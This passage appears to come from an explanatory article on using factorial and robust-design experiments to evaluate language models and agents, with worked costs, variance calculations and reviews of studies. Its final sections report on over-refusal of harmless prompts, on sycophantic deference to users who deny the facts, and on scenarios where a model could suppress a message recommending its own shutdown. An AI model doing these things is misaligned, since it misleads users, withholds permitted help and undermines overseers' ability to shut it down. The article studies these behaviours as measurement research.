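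The comparison is a little unfair to Taguchi, since a two-level table cannot show that a medium fit is best. But JMP's *Experiments for Robust Process and Product Design* (2025) describes a 36-run design for four control and three noise factors, which software generates to fit a list of effects. The list includes curvature in the control factors and every two-factor interaction except those between noise factors. That is half the size of the connector experiment, and it covers the interactions the engineers missed. (Curvature only makes sense for numerical factors, such as temperature or a length limit. There is no midpoint between two system prompts.)

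### Two ways to use 16 cells

The refund company's crossed array runs four systems under four noise conditions, which makes 16 cells. A combined array of the same size runs all eight combinations of criteria, effort and format, each under only two of those conditions. A system runs under the two marked-up conditions if its codes for A, B and C multiply to +1, and under the two plain ones otherwise. The company needs no new texts for the combined array.

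Georgia Tech's slides compare these designs, along with a third that has only two noise factors:

| 16-cell design | Clear effects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, six factors | All nine control-by-noise interactions | No main effect is clear |
| Combined, six factors | Three control main effects and six control-by-noise interactions | Interactions between layout and the control factors are aliased with interactions among control factors |
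| Combined, without layout | All five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions | Nothing learned about layout |

With the combined array, the company would not have credited structured answers with a 6-point gain that was caused by combining high effort with the criteria. The estimated effect of format would have been zero. The gain would have appeared in a column shared by the criteria-by-effort and format-by-layout interactions, and the company would have had to judge which was the more likely cause.

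However, the combined array is harder to use and interpret than a crossed array, as Georgia Tech notes. Each row of the crossed array shows how one system performs under all four conditions. In the combined array, the company tests each system under only one English and one Swahili condition, with different wordings, so it has to estimate the system's language gap from a fitted equation. The log variance of a row is also no longer a useful check.

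A higher resolution does not always help. For six factors, a 16-cell combined array of resolution IV also has all its main effects clear. Georgia Tech advises against it because none of its two-factor interactions is clear, and robust design depends on some of those interactions.

### What a run costs

The criticism about waste matters less when each run produces one short answer. Suppose a refund claim and its instructions take 500 tokens, and the model writes 200 tokens at low effort and 2,000 at high effort. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the company's 3,200 answers would cost about $114. Running all 64 combinations of its six factors would cost about $454, or $19 with the cheaper MiniMax M2.7. The four noise conditions already include every pairing of wording and language, and a program can add the missing layouts,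 so there is little extra text to check.

In that case the company might as well run every combination and avoid aliasing. The textbook supplement acknowledges that large designs may be no problem where 72 runs are as easy as 16, and that many of Taguchi's successes came from cheap, high-volume manufacturing. But full designs become expensive as factors are added. Ten two-level factors make 1,024 cells, which would cost about $7,300 at the GPT-5.5 prices.

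Agents cost far more to test, because they may call a model dozens or hundreds of times per task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass of GPT-5.5 over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, at $760. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), nine models each attempted machine-checked proofs for 341 tasks in advanced mathematics, at a total cost of $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Some agent tests are much cheaper. *CFAgentBench* (2026) estimates that running 40 construction-finance tasks five times each with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $57.

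If one such pass is the price of a cell, the totals are roughly:

| Test | 1 cell | 16 cells | 64 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 refund claims | $7 | $114 | $454 |
| CFAgentBench | $57 | $910 | $3,600 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $760 | $12,200 | $48,600 |
| AutoformBench | $14,000 | $223,000 | $893,000 |

Choosing 32 cells over 72 would save about $30,000 on SWE-bench Verified, so the old criticism of crossed arrays still applies to agents. Cells can also differ greatly in price. In *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $0.35 for one model to $129.14 for another, and attempts took 6.8 hours on average. If the model is one of the control factors, one expensive model could use up most of the budget.

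Evaluators can reduce the number of runs in each cell by dropping tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This filter removed 44–70% of tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but it predicted their actual scores less well. It could also suit a factorial experiment, since tasks that every system solves or fails cannot reveal an effect. However, the measured effects would probably be larger than those on the full benchmark.

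Shi and colleagues instead stop an agent early once a classifier is confident that it will succeed or fail. This shifts an agent's success rate by only one or two points on average, but an interaction can be that small. A classifier trained on ordinary prompts might also make more mistakes on badly typed ones.

### More cells do not replace more items

The refund experiment has 3,200 answers but only 200 claims. If those claims happen to be easy, every cell's score will be too high, and adding cells won't help. Comparing cells cancels out each claim's overall difficulty, but not differences in how a factor affects each claim. For example, changing the language may affect a claim that depends on a hard-to-translate phrase more than one that is equally clear in both languages.

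Suppose the true language gap varies between claims with a standard deviation of s, and a single answer varies by chance with a standard deviation of e. With n claims and m cells, half in each language, the variance of the estimated gap is

s²/n + 4e²/(nm)

More cells reduce only the second term. If s and e are both 30 points, the standard errors are:

| Claims | Cells | Answers | Standard error of the gap |
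|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 64 | 12,800 | 2.2 points |
| 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 1.2 points |

The extra cells would separate effects that the 16-cell design aliases, but they would barely improve precision. Analysing the 3,200 answers as if they were independent would understate the standard error, giving about 1.4 points instead of 2.4. The company can avoid this by calculating the language gap for each claim separately and measuring how much the 200 gaps vary. The same method works for an interaction.

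Agent evaluations often have too few tasks. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared agents on tasks that all of them had attempted. On 48 software repairs, one agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $170.78. The score difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Across seven benchmarks, the researchers took the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent matched and compared each with the next more expensive one in that group. In 27 of 35 comparisons, they could not confirm that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

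Their test counts only the tasks on which two agents get different results. Even if the same agent wins every one of these, it needs at least six wins for a p-value below 0.05, since six give 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031 and five give 0.063. With 48 tasks, six wins is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, which is the smallest the test can detect. With 307 tasks, the smallest is about 2 points. A factorial experiment can detect somewhat smaller effects because each task contributes several answers at each level of a factor, but 48 tasks are still a small sample of the work an agent might do.

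### Why run order matters

A model accessed over the internet may behave differently at different times of the day or week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4o solve one physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variance in its average score, and on their own moved that average across a range of about 14 points out of 100. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper processing when demand is high.

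Evidence from one problem and one older model is weak, and other models seem more stable. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable results over five days for an agent using GPT-4.1. In *GardenBench*'s (2026) daily tests over two weeks, Claude Opus 5 varied only mildly, while DeepSeek's V4 models varied much more. No model showed a consistent trend.

Sudden changes are a bigger danger. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same predictions about materials for 18 months, and one change to the service in November 2024 shifted the errors sharply within a day. The effect of a factor can also change over time. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) compared two reasoning-effort settings on four dates, about two weeks apart. The gap between the settings changed even though the test stayed the same, mainly because results at the low setting changed.

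Batching may add to this, because providers process many users' requests together and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic and occasionally the answer. None of these studies measured that effect separately.

Run order matters when some factors change less often than others. Suppose the refund company tests one system per day from Monday to Thursday, and the model's accuracy shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. If only two of those days use the criteria, the estimated effect of the criteria has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many claims the company tests. The daily shifts affect the language gap less, because English and Swahili claims are tested on the same day and a good day raises accuracy on both. They also don't distort the comparison of gaps between systems, unless they affect one language more than the other.

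Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after field trials in which a farmer could irrigate only whole plots but could sow several varieties in each. It needs two estimates of error, one for differences between days and one for differences within a day. Taguchi often played down randomisation, and according to the textbook supplement, many of his followers probably ran split-plot experiments without realising it, because it was often convenient to set up one row of the inner array and run the whole outer array on it.

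The company can easily avoid a split-plot because changing a system prompt takes no effort, but a researcher who trains models cannot. Each trained model is one plot, and asking it more questions doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. The study of five training ingredients therefore trained every combination twice.

### Randomising, blocking and repeating

A good schedule for the refund experiment would divide the 200 claims into ten blocks of 20. The company runs each claim in all 16 cells, so a block has 320 requests, which it sends in random order before starting the next block. If the provider updates the model halfway through the experiment, most blocks fall entirely before or after the update, and comparisons between cells within those blocks remain fair. In the block that the update interrupts, the random order keeps the update from favouring any one cell. Spreading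 the blocks over different hours and days also makes the average less dependent on conditions at any one time.

If a service changes quickly, the company could send all 16 versions of a claim at once. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* does this with pairs of requests, so that the service is in the same state for both. Saving the time and the exact model version with every answer also helps.

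Repeats should run on another day, in a new random order. Sending two identical requests a second apart reveals the randomness in the model's choice of words, but not changes in the service. If repeats are expensive, an evaluator can repeat only some of the items. Arnal and colleagues ran most of their tasks once per model, but ran 72 representative tasks three times on each of two models. Each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

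Other agents are less consistent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which success can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight attempts. The article also estimates that running one set of nine agent benchmarks eight times would raise the cost from about $40,000 to $320,000.

### Using the smallest effects as error

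If an experiment has one result per cell and no repeats, treating the smallest effects as random error, as the analyst of the speedometer cables did, can underestimate the error and make noise look like real effects. The textbook supplement illustrates this with 15 random numbers, five of which passed as real effects. Their true variance is 1, but the seven smallest have an average square of just 0.073 because they were selected for being small.

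Dividing the largest square by 0.073 gives a ratio of 20.1, far above the 5% significance threshold of 5.59. With the correct variance, the ratio would be 1.46, well below the corresponding threshold of 3.84. George Box reanalysed the cable data and found that two factors stood out as important instead of eight.

Evaluators who use short questions do not need this shortcut, because the variation between items gives them a separate estimate of error. The shortcut is more tempting when they test agents, because a long and expensive run may produce only one score.

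### An experiment with 144 cells and no repeats

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, ran such an experiment. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, had to build models of how people play a word game in a network. The researchers varied six factors:

- the agent
- the task, which was to predict a player's next action or to simulate a whole game
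- which of two measures of quality the agent had to optimise
- reasoning effort, at three levels
- which third of the data they held back for testing
- whether the agent saw all the remaining data or half of it

They ran each of the 144 combinations once, and discarded four runs whose simulations broke the rules of the game too often.

An experiment with one run per cell can still use several runs to estimate each effect. He and colleagues split their experiment into eight groups by agent, task and target measure. A full group has 18 runs, with six at each level of effort that differ only in the data. Averaging the six runs at each level gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of effort, provided that this effect is similar across the data.

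This was enough to show that higher effort uses more resources. Median token use, excluding text reused from a cache, rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. A combined score that rises with quality and falls with cost and time decreased with effort in all eight groups, significantly in seven. However, cost and time have half the weight in that score, so it would decrease even if quality stayed the same.

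The evidence about quality is weaker. After correction for multiple tests, effort had no significant overall effect on the target measure in any of the four combinations of task and measure. He and colleagues conclude that more effort does not bring a matching gain in quality. But quality tended to rise with effort in two of the four combinations, with uncorrected p-values of 0.037 and 0.009 for the trend, so a larger experiment might well find a gain.

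The design also cannot measure how much an agent's results vary across repeats of the same assignment. The leftover variation combines that randomness with any interactions the analysis omits, such as effort helping more when data are scarce. One of the discarded runs, at maximum effort, produced a simulator that followed the rules in only 1 of 900 simulations. Without a repeat, it is unclear whether that combination of settings fails often or failed once by chance.

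Repeats would not have separated the effects of data and prompt wording in the Codex prediction runs. The 18 runs where Codex saw all the available data used an older wording, and every run with half the data used the newer one. He and colleagues do not treat the difference as causal. They would have avoided this problem by running both amounts of data with the same prompt in each block.

He and colleagues left repeats to future work because of the expense, citing one run that cost more than $33 and took over 70 minutes. The median run cost much less, at $0.60 for Codex and $4.19 for Claude Code. Running all 144 cells a second time might have cost several hundred dollars in model fees, which seems worth paying to estimate the agents' randomness.

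### Choosing a design

1. Work out the price of one cell, including the labour of preparing and checking the texts. Set aside part of the budget for repeats and a confirmation run.
2. Decide on the smallest difference that would change the decision, and use enough items to detect it.
3. If the budget covers every combination of factors with that many items, run them all. For short questions it often will.
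4. If it doesn't, list the effects the decision depends on and find the smallest table that keeps them clear. A crossed array is a good choice for comparing how each system copes with noise, and a combined array for also learning which control factors raise the average. It is better to drop a doubtful factor than to alias an important effect.
5. Include every cell in every block and randomise the order. If a factor can change only between blocks, analyse the experiment as a split-plot.
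6. Before looking at the results, decide how to estimate the error from the variation between items and between repeats.

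## Would it be better to sample prompts at random?

The refund experiment treats wording as a factor with two levels, the original claim and one reworded version. But the company wants to know how its system handles all the ways customers might word a claim. The main alternative to robust design addresses this question by treating the prompts in a study as a sample from a population of acceptable prompts. Researchers estimate how much results vary across the population, then average over enough prompts that this variation has little effect on the average. They don't need to find a robust setting, or even to know which features of a prompt matter.

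The approach comes from educational testing, where researchers call it generalizability theory. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory divides the error into variance components, one for each source, such as the raters, the test questions and the occasion.

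### Two stages and a coefficient

Suppose a language model grades essays. In the first stage, the generalizability study or G-study, a researcher has it grade the same essays with several prompts, several times each, and estimates the variance components. In the second stage, the decision study or D-study, the researcher uses those components to predict how reliable the grades would be with other numbers of prompts and runs. The usual measure of reliability is the generalizability coefficient:

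σ²ₚ/(σ²ₚ + σ²_δ)

Here σ²ₚ is the variance between the essays' true averages over all acceptable prompts, and σ²_δ is the error variance that can change the order of the essays. With q prompts and r runs of each,

σ²_δ = a/q + b/(qr)

where a is the variance from prompts that favour some essays over others, and b is the variance between runs. If σ²ₚ is 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the D-study gives:

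| Prompts | Runs of each | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.275 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.89 |

Four runs of one prompt take as many model calls as one run each of four prompts, but only using more prompts reduces both the error from prompts and the error from runs. A prompt that makes the model equally harsh on every essay doesn't affect the generalizability coefficient, because the essays' ranking stays the same. Harshness does matter if there is a pass mark, so a second measure, the dependability coefficient, counts it as error too.

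In Kishore's simulated ratings, each combination of prompt and model agreed closely with itself over five runs, with agreement between 0.91 and 0.94. When variation across prompts and models also counted as error, the coefficient for a single rating was 0.74. Five runs of the same prompt and model raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings, one for each pairing of two prompts with two models, raised it to 0.88.

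A few prompts give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between prompts. With four prompts, Kishore's 95% interval for the variance in severity between prompts runs from 0.016 to 0.996, and grading more essays would hardly narrow it. If prompt effects follow a normal distribution, the interval runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate with five prompts, and from about half to three times with ten. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

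### How much do prompts matter?

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran ten prompts 100 times on each model, and a program scored the originality of the ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
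| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Same model and prompt, different run | 11% | 34% |

Interactions between model and prompt account for most of the rest. But the 36% mixes nuisance variation with the effects of deliberate strategies, because the study uses a single variance component for both. Five of the ten prompts used these strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Only four were small changes to the wording, layout, order or spelling of the basic prompt. A developer can choose the strategies, so they are levels of a control factor.

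Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a much smaller share on MMLU, where prompt wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter, so the token limit cut off many answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, but the finding that prompts hardly matter depends on which prompts count as acceptable.

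These percentages also have different denominators. Haase and colleagues divide up the variance of single responses, whereas Messing divides up the variance of the final average. If prompts shift a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and single answers otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, prompts cause 4/(4 + 1,600), or 0.25%, of the variance in single answers. In a score from one prompt and 200 items, they cause 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, because averaging divides the other variance by 200 but leaves the variance from prompts unchanged. An effect size below 0.005, as in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, could therefore still matter to a leaderboard.

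For the same reason, ordinary confidence intervals can become less reliable as a test grows. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Each interval was based on one prompt and one scoring model, and should have contained the true average 95% of the time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one prompt and scoring model.

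Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared prompt noise with the differences researchers want to measure. They put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, using 30 versions of the system prompt, and separately ran one version ten times. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across prompts to the standard deviation across runs, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs.

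The ratio is a harsh test because it adds the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise, which overstates their combined size if the errors are independent. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, the sum is 1.2, but the correct figure is 0.85. The ratio also describes the noise in a single answer. If the prompts' effects were independent, averaging over all 30 prompts would divide the prompt noise by about 5.5. So the study gives good reason to distrust a model's position on a cultural map when it comes from one prompt, but averages may be much more reliable. Under the neutral prompts, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed were in the same half of the map, as in earlier work.

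### When a language model does the scoring

When one model judges another's answers, the judge adds variance. Messing had three judges rate the safety of 141 responses, using five prompts and eight repeats. The choice of judge and its interactions with responses and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance in the average safety score, while the main effect of the prompts accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with a single judge and prompt, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using all three judges, five prompts and eight repeats would require 120 times as many and cut the error by only another 5%.

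More items can't compensate for having one judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments, mainly of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), by nine judges who scored every answer three times. If judges favour different systems, the coefficient for a single judge can never exceed

σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. The number of items doesn't appear. For items from MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones, so the result depends on which judges an evaluator would accept. Anand also collected 17 improvements that papers had reported on MT-Bench. All were smaller than the difference that one judge could reliably detect.

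Asking judges which of two answers is better almost removed the problem, raising the ceiling to 0.986, although that estimate rests on only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This order effect is easier to fix than disagreement between judges, because there are only two orders and an evaluator can run both and average the results.

Repeating a request shows how much a judge's scores vary only if the judge generates a new response each time. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a stored response for 99.8% of repeated requests, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Newly generated scores can vary a lot. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, had GPT-4o mini score the same answers ten times, and the resulting 95% intervals were about as wide as the typical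 gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Manufacturers have a standard test for this kind of noise, called gauge repeatability and reproducibility. Several operators measure the same parts several times, and an engineer calculates how much of the variation comes from the parts and how much from the measuring. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) adopted the principle of checking an instrument before using it, but not the calculation. They set their pass marks in advance, and their judges failed both main tests.

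One test had a model estimate twice the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was right. The median rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.90, even though the probabilities typically changed by less than 0.01. In about 84% of the problems, the solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was almost nothing to rank. In generalizability theory's terms, σ²ₚ was close to zero, so the coefficient would have been low even with an excellent instrument. More repeats would not have helped, since in a simulation with 748,000 calls, the test failed in all 500 trials. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains more generally that such coefficients depend partly on the answers being scored and don't describe the judge alone.

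The other test asked a judge to rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then repeated the same requests a day later. Only 78 of the rankings matched exactly, and the test required 99. That standard was very strict, because swapping two neighbours counted as a failure, and the top choice was the same in 95 cases. Later tests found about as much disagreement within a day as between days, so an overnight change was not the cause. Averaging could help here, and Zhu and Zhang's simulations suggest that combining five rankings would raise exact agreement to about 98%.

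A reliable judge can still be wrong. When Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated models, the texts' scores differed more, which increased σ²ₚ and therefore the coefficient. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer grading criteria made five judges agree more with each other but not with people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapted the gauge test to panels of judges and found that the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU. Only comparisons with correct answers or human grades can reveal errors that the judges share.

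### Testing many prompts on a small budget

Running every item with 100 prompts costs 100 times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method, PromptEval. It starts with a grid that has one row per prompt template and one column per item, and tests only a small share of the cells, chosen so that each template and each item appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then fits the model

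P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how well template i works and βⱼ how difficult item j is. This is the Rasch model, which exam designers use with students in place of templates. The fitted values fill in the missing cells, and averaging each row gives an estimated score for each template. If one template happened to get easier items than another, the model corrects for it.

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 prompt templates, using only as much compute as two ordinary evaluations. An evaluator can use the median as a typical result, or the 5th percentile as the result for a user who writes poor prompts. Estimating extreme percentiles usually takes more data than estimating the median.

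PromptEval relies on an assumption much like the one behind Taguchi's small tables: templates and items have additive effects on the log-odds, so a template that helps with one item helps with all of them. This assumption fails when a wording helps with some items and hurts with others. These opposite effects may still cancel out in a template's average, and the method did well in tests against complete grids, but its predictions for single cells should be trusted less.

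Developers also use such grids to pick the best prompt, and the score they then report for it tends to be too high. If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tested on its own 200 items, the highest score will be about 87%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects both the selected prompt's score and its margin of error for this selection. PromptEval does not make that correction, because it was designed to describe a fixed set of prompts.

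Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, reduced prompt noise more simply by drawing a new format, task description, set of worked examples and set of option labels for every item, instead of using one prompt format for a whole benchmark. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 2 points for prompts and 40 for answers, a test of 2,000 items with one prompt has a standard error of √(4 + 0.8), or 2.2 points. With a new prompt for each item, the standard error is √((4 + 1,600)/2,000), or 0.9 points, for the same number of answers. In their experiments, averaging several such runs gave results as stable as averaging runs with fixed prompts, with less than half the computation.

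A company that tests its system on a random sample of real customer messages gets this benefit automatically. Each message has its own wording, so the ordinary standard error already includes the variation in wording. But the company can't tell whether the system failed on a message because the case was hard or because the customer worded it badly.

### Averaging over prompts as a remedy

Averaging over prompts can also improve a system's results. Thelwall (2026), in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen large language model scores*, had Google's Gemma 3 rate the quality of 2,780 research articles using 58 similar prompts. Averaging the scores from equivalent prompts improved the ratings, and it was a good strategy for every other model tested. The best single prompt for one model did not work well for every other model, and the prompts that suited Gemma were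 almost the opposite of those that suited ChatGPT-4.1 mini. When Messing had judges rate each answer on Chatbot Arena, averages over five prompts and three judges agreed with the human voter in 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for one judge. The gain was only 1.3 points when the judges compared two answers directly.

For right-or-wrong decisions, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote, which helps only on items that the model usually gets right. Suppose a model judges five rewordings of a claim and its errors are independent. If it has a 70% chance of judging each rewording correctly, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

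Voting would also do little about the refund company's language gap. Five Swahili rewordings of each claim would multiply the cost by five, and they would all share whatever makes Swahili difficult for the system. Adding the decision criteria narrows the gap and makes the prompt only slightly longer. Averaging works better on scattered errors with no identifiable cause.

### Random samples or fixed levels?

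For an evaluator who wants one fair score per model, a random sample of prompts is clearly better, and Taguchi's tables add little. The random sample supports a claim about the population it came from, including wordings that nobody has tested, while an experiment with fixed levels supports claims only about those levels.

In practice, samples of prompts are rarely random. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies (a basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning and an imitation of document search) as a sample from all the strategies in common use. Its finding that prompts cause little variance may well be right for those three. But the researchers chose them because they are well known, and no formula can make up for the lack of random sampling.

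Fixed levels are better for finding causes. In Messing's MMLU test, an evaluator could have inferred from a variance share of 70% that something was badly wrong with the prompts, but not which instruction was missing. Including a factor with the levels "asks for a letter" and "doesn't ask" would have revealed it immediately. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. By comparing the tones separately, they found that friendly and combative prompts both tended to push models in the same direction on the map. If they had treated all 30 prompts as interchangeable, that consistent shift would have looked like random noise.

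A developer also can't tell from a variance component alone how to reduce it. To learn that, the developer has to estimate it under more than one control setting, as in a crossed array.

### A crossed design with random paraphrases

The refund company can combine the two approaches. It keeps the four systems in its inner array and keeps language as a fixed factor, because it wants to know about English and Swahili in particular. It drops the distinction between "original" and "reworded" and asks people who resemble its customers to restate each of the 200 claims, so that each has two wordings in English and two in Swahili. A program randomly gives each text a plain or marked-up layout. Every system judges every text twice.

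This design needs 800 texts, as before, and 6,400 answers instead of 3,200. The language gap and its interaction with the criteria come from comparing averages, as in the original design. The variance due to wording comes from comparing pairs of answers about the same claim. If wording matters, two answers to the same text should both be right more often than answers to two different wordings. For answers scored 0 or 1, the difference between those two shares is exactly the wording variance. The results for Swahili might look like this (the figures are invented):

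| Swahili claims | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 65% | 83% |
| Both right, same wording twice | 56% | 77% |
| Both right, two different wordings | 50% | 75% |
| Variance due to wording | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Variance between runs | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The variance between runs, the term missing from Brittlebench's figures, is the first row minus the second.

The criteria cut the wording variance by two-thirds. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because accuracy also rose. But wording's share of the total variance fell too, from 26% to 14%, so the ceiling effect is probably not the whole explanation. The company has learned that the criteria make its system less sensitive to wording in general, without having to define how the paraphrases differ.

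Two wordings per claim are enough because the company pools the comparison over 200 claims. In Kishore's data, all the texts shared the same four prompts, which left only four prompt effects for estimating a variance. Even with 200 claims, each wording variance in the table would have a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.015. The drop from 0.06 to 0.02 would be distinguishable from chance, but a drop half that size might not be, and the company would need several hundred more claims to detect it.

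## Does the method work for refusals, sycophancy and rare failures?

Most of the experiments so far measure accuracy. Safety evaluators also want to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests, agrees with users who are wrong, or acts against the wishes of the people it works for. A factorial experiment can measure any of these behaviours that happens often enough to count.

### Pressing a model to agree

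Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, studied it with something close to a robust design experiment. The system prompt is in effect the control factor, and tells the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The noise factors are four kinds of pressure from the user, each present or absent:

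- directive control: demands for obedience
- personal derogation: mild insults about the model's competence
- conditional approval: a promise of future approval if the model complies
- reality denial: an insistence that the model accept the user's account of the facts

This makes 32 cells (2 × 2⁴). An and colleagues ran all of them on six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy and deference. To measure deference, they added a hint that the user believed a particular wrong answer, and had a second language model judge whether the reply went along with it.

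They then fitted a logistic regression for each model and measure. With the usual −1 and +1 coding, switching a factor on changes the log-odds by twice its coefficient. Reality denial had the most consistent effect. Its coefficient for GPT-5's deference is 2.34, so it multiplied the odds of yielding by about 109. For the three open Qwen3 models, it multiplied the odds by 3.4 to 4.9. An and colleagues conclude that open models are more vulnerable than proprietary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 result.

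The satisfaction-first system prompt lowered accuracy in every model and raised deference in every model, although the rise for Qwen3-Max was not significant. How much the choice of system prompt matters depends on the user. The published coefficients show how many times higher the odds of yielding are under the satisfaction-first prompt than under the accuracy-first one:

| Model | Without reality denial | With reality denial |
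|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 3.9 |

The difference between the columns is statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. With those two models, the accuracy-first prompt helps a lot when the user is cooperative but hardly at all when the user denies reality. A developer who tested the prompt only on cooperative users would overestimate how much it helps.

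The accuracy results for the open models are more encouraging. If Qwen3-14B started at 80% accuracy, reality denial would lower it to about 75% under the accuracy-first prompt and 44% under the other prompt. Developers hope to find this kind of control-by-noise interaction, and the two other open models show a weaker version of it.

The experiment has no neutral system prompt, so it can't show whether asking for accuracy improves on a model's default behaviour. An and colleagues also left out the interactions among the four kinds of pressure, although 32 cells are enough to estimate them and a user who insults a model may well make demands too. Reality denial is partly a signal factor because it is an instruction, so some of the yielding may be obedience rather than flattery.

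### Refusals and misbehaviour

Refusal rates can depend heavily on the system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers requests about biological research, includes a check of five models on 36 prompts under four system prompt framings. The refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of that larger variation came from a framing that stressed safety restrictions, so the models were partly following instructions.

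A steady refusal rate isn't necessarily a good one. A model that complies with everything is perfectly consistent, and three models in the main test showed almost no ability to pick out even the requests they should have refused. In *IndicSafe* (2026), by contrast, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Every cell of an experiment on refusals therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that an average refusal rate can also hide cases where a model refuses one paraphrase of a request and complies with another.

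The largest factorial study of misbehaviour is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The team built 11 workplace scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. They varied 12 factors and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They set each factor at random for every sample instead of using an orthogonal array. With this many samples, random settings are nearly balanced, and they easily handle factors with five or eight levels.

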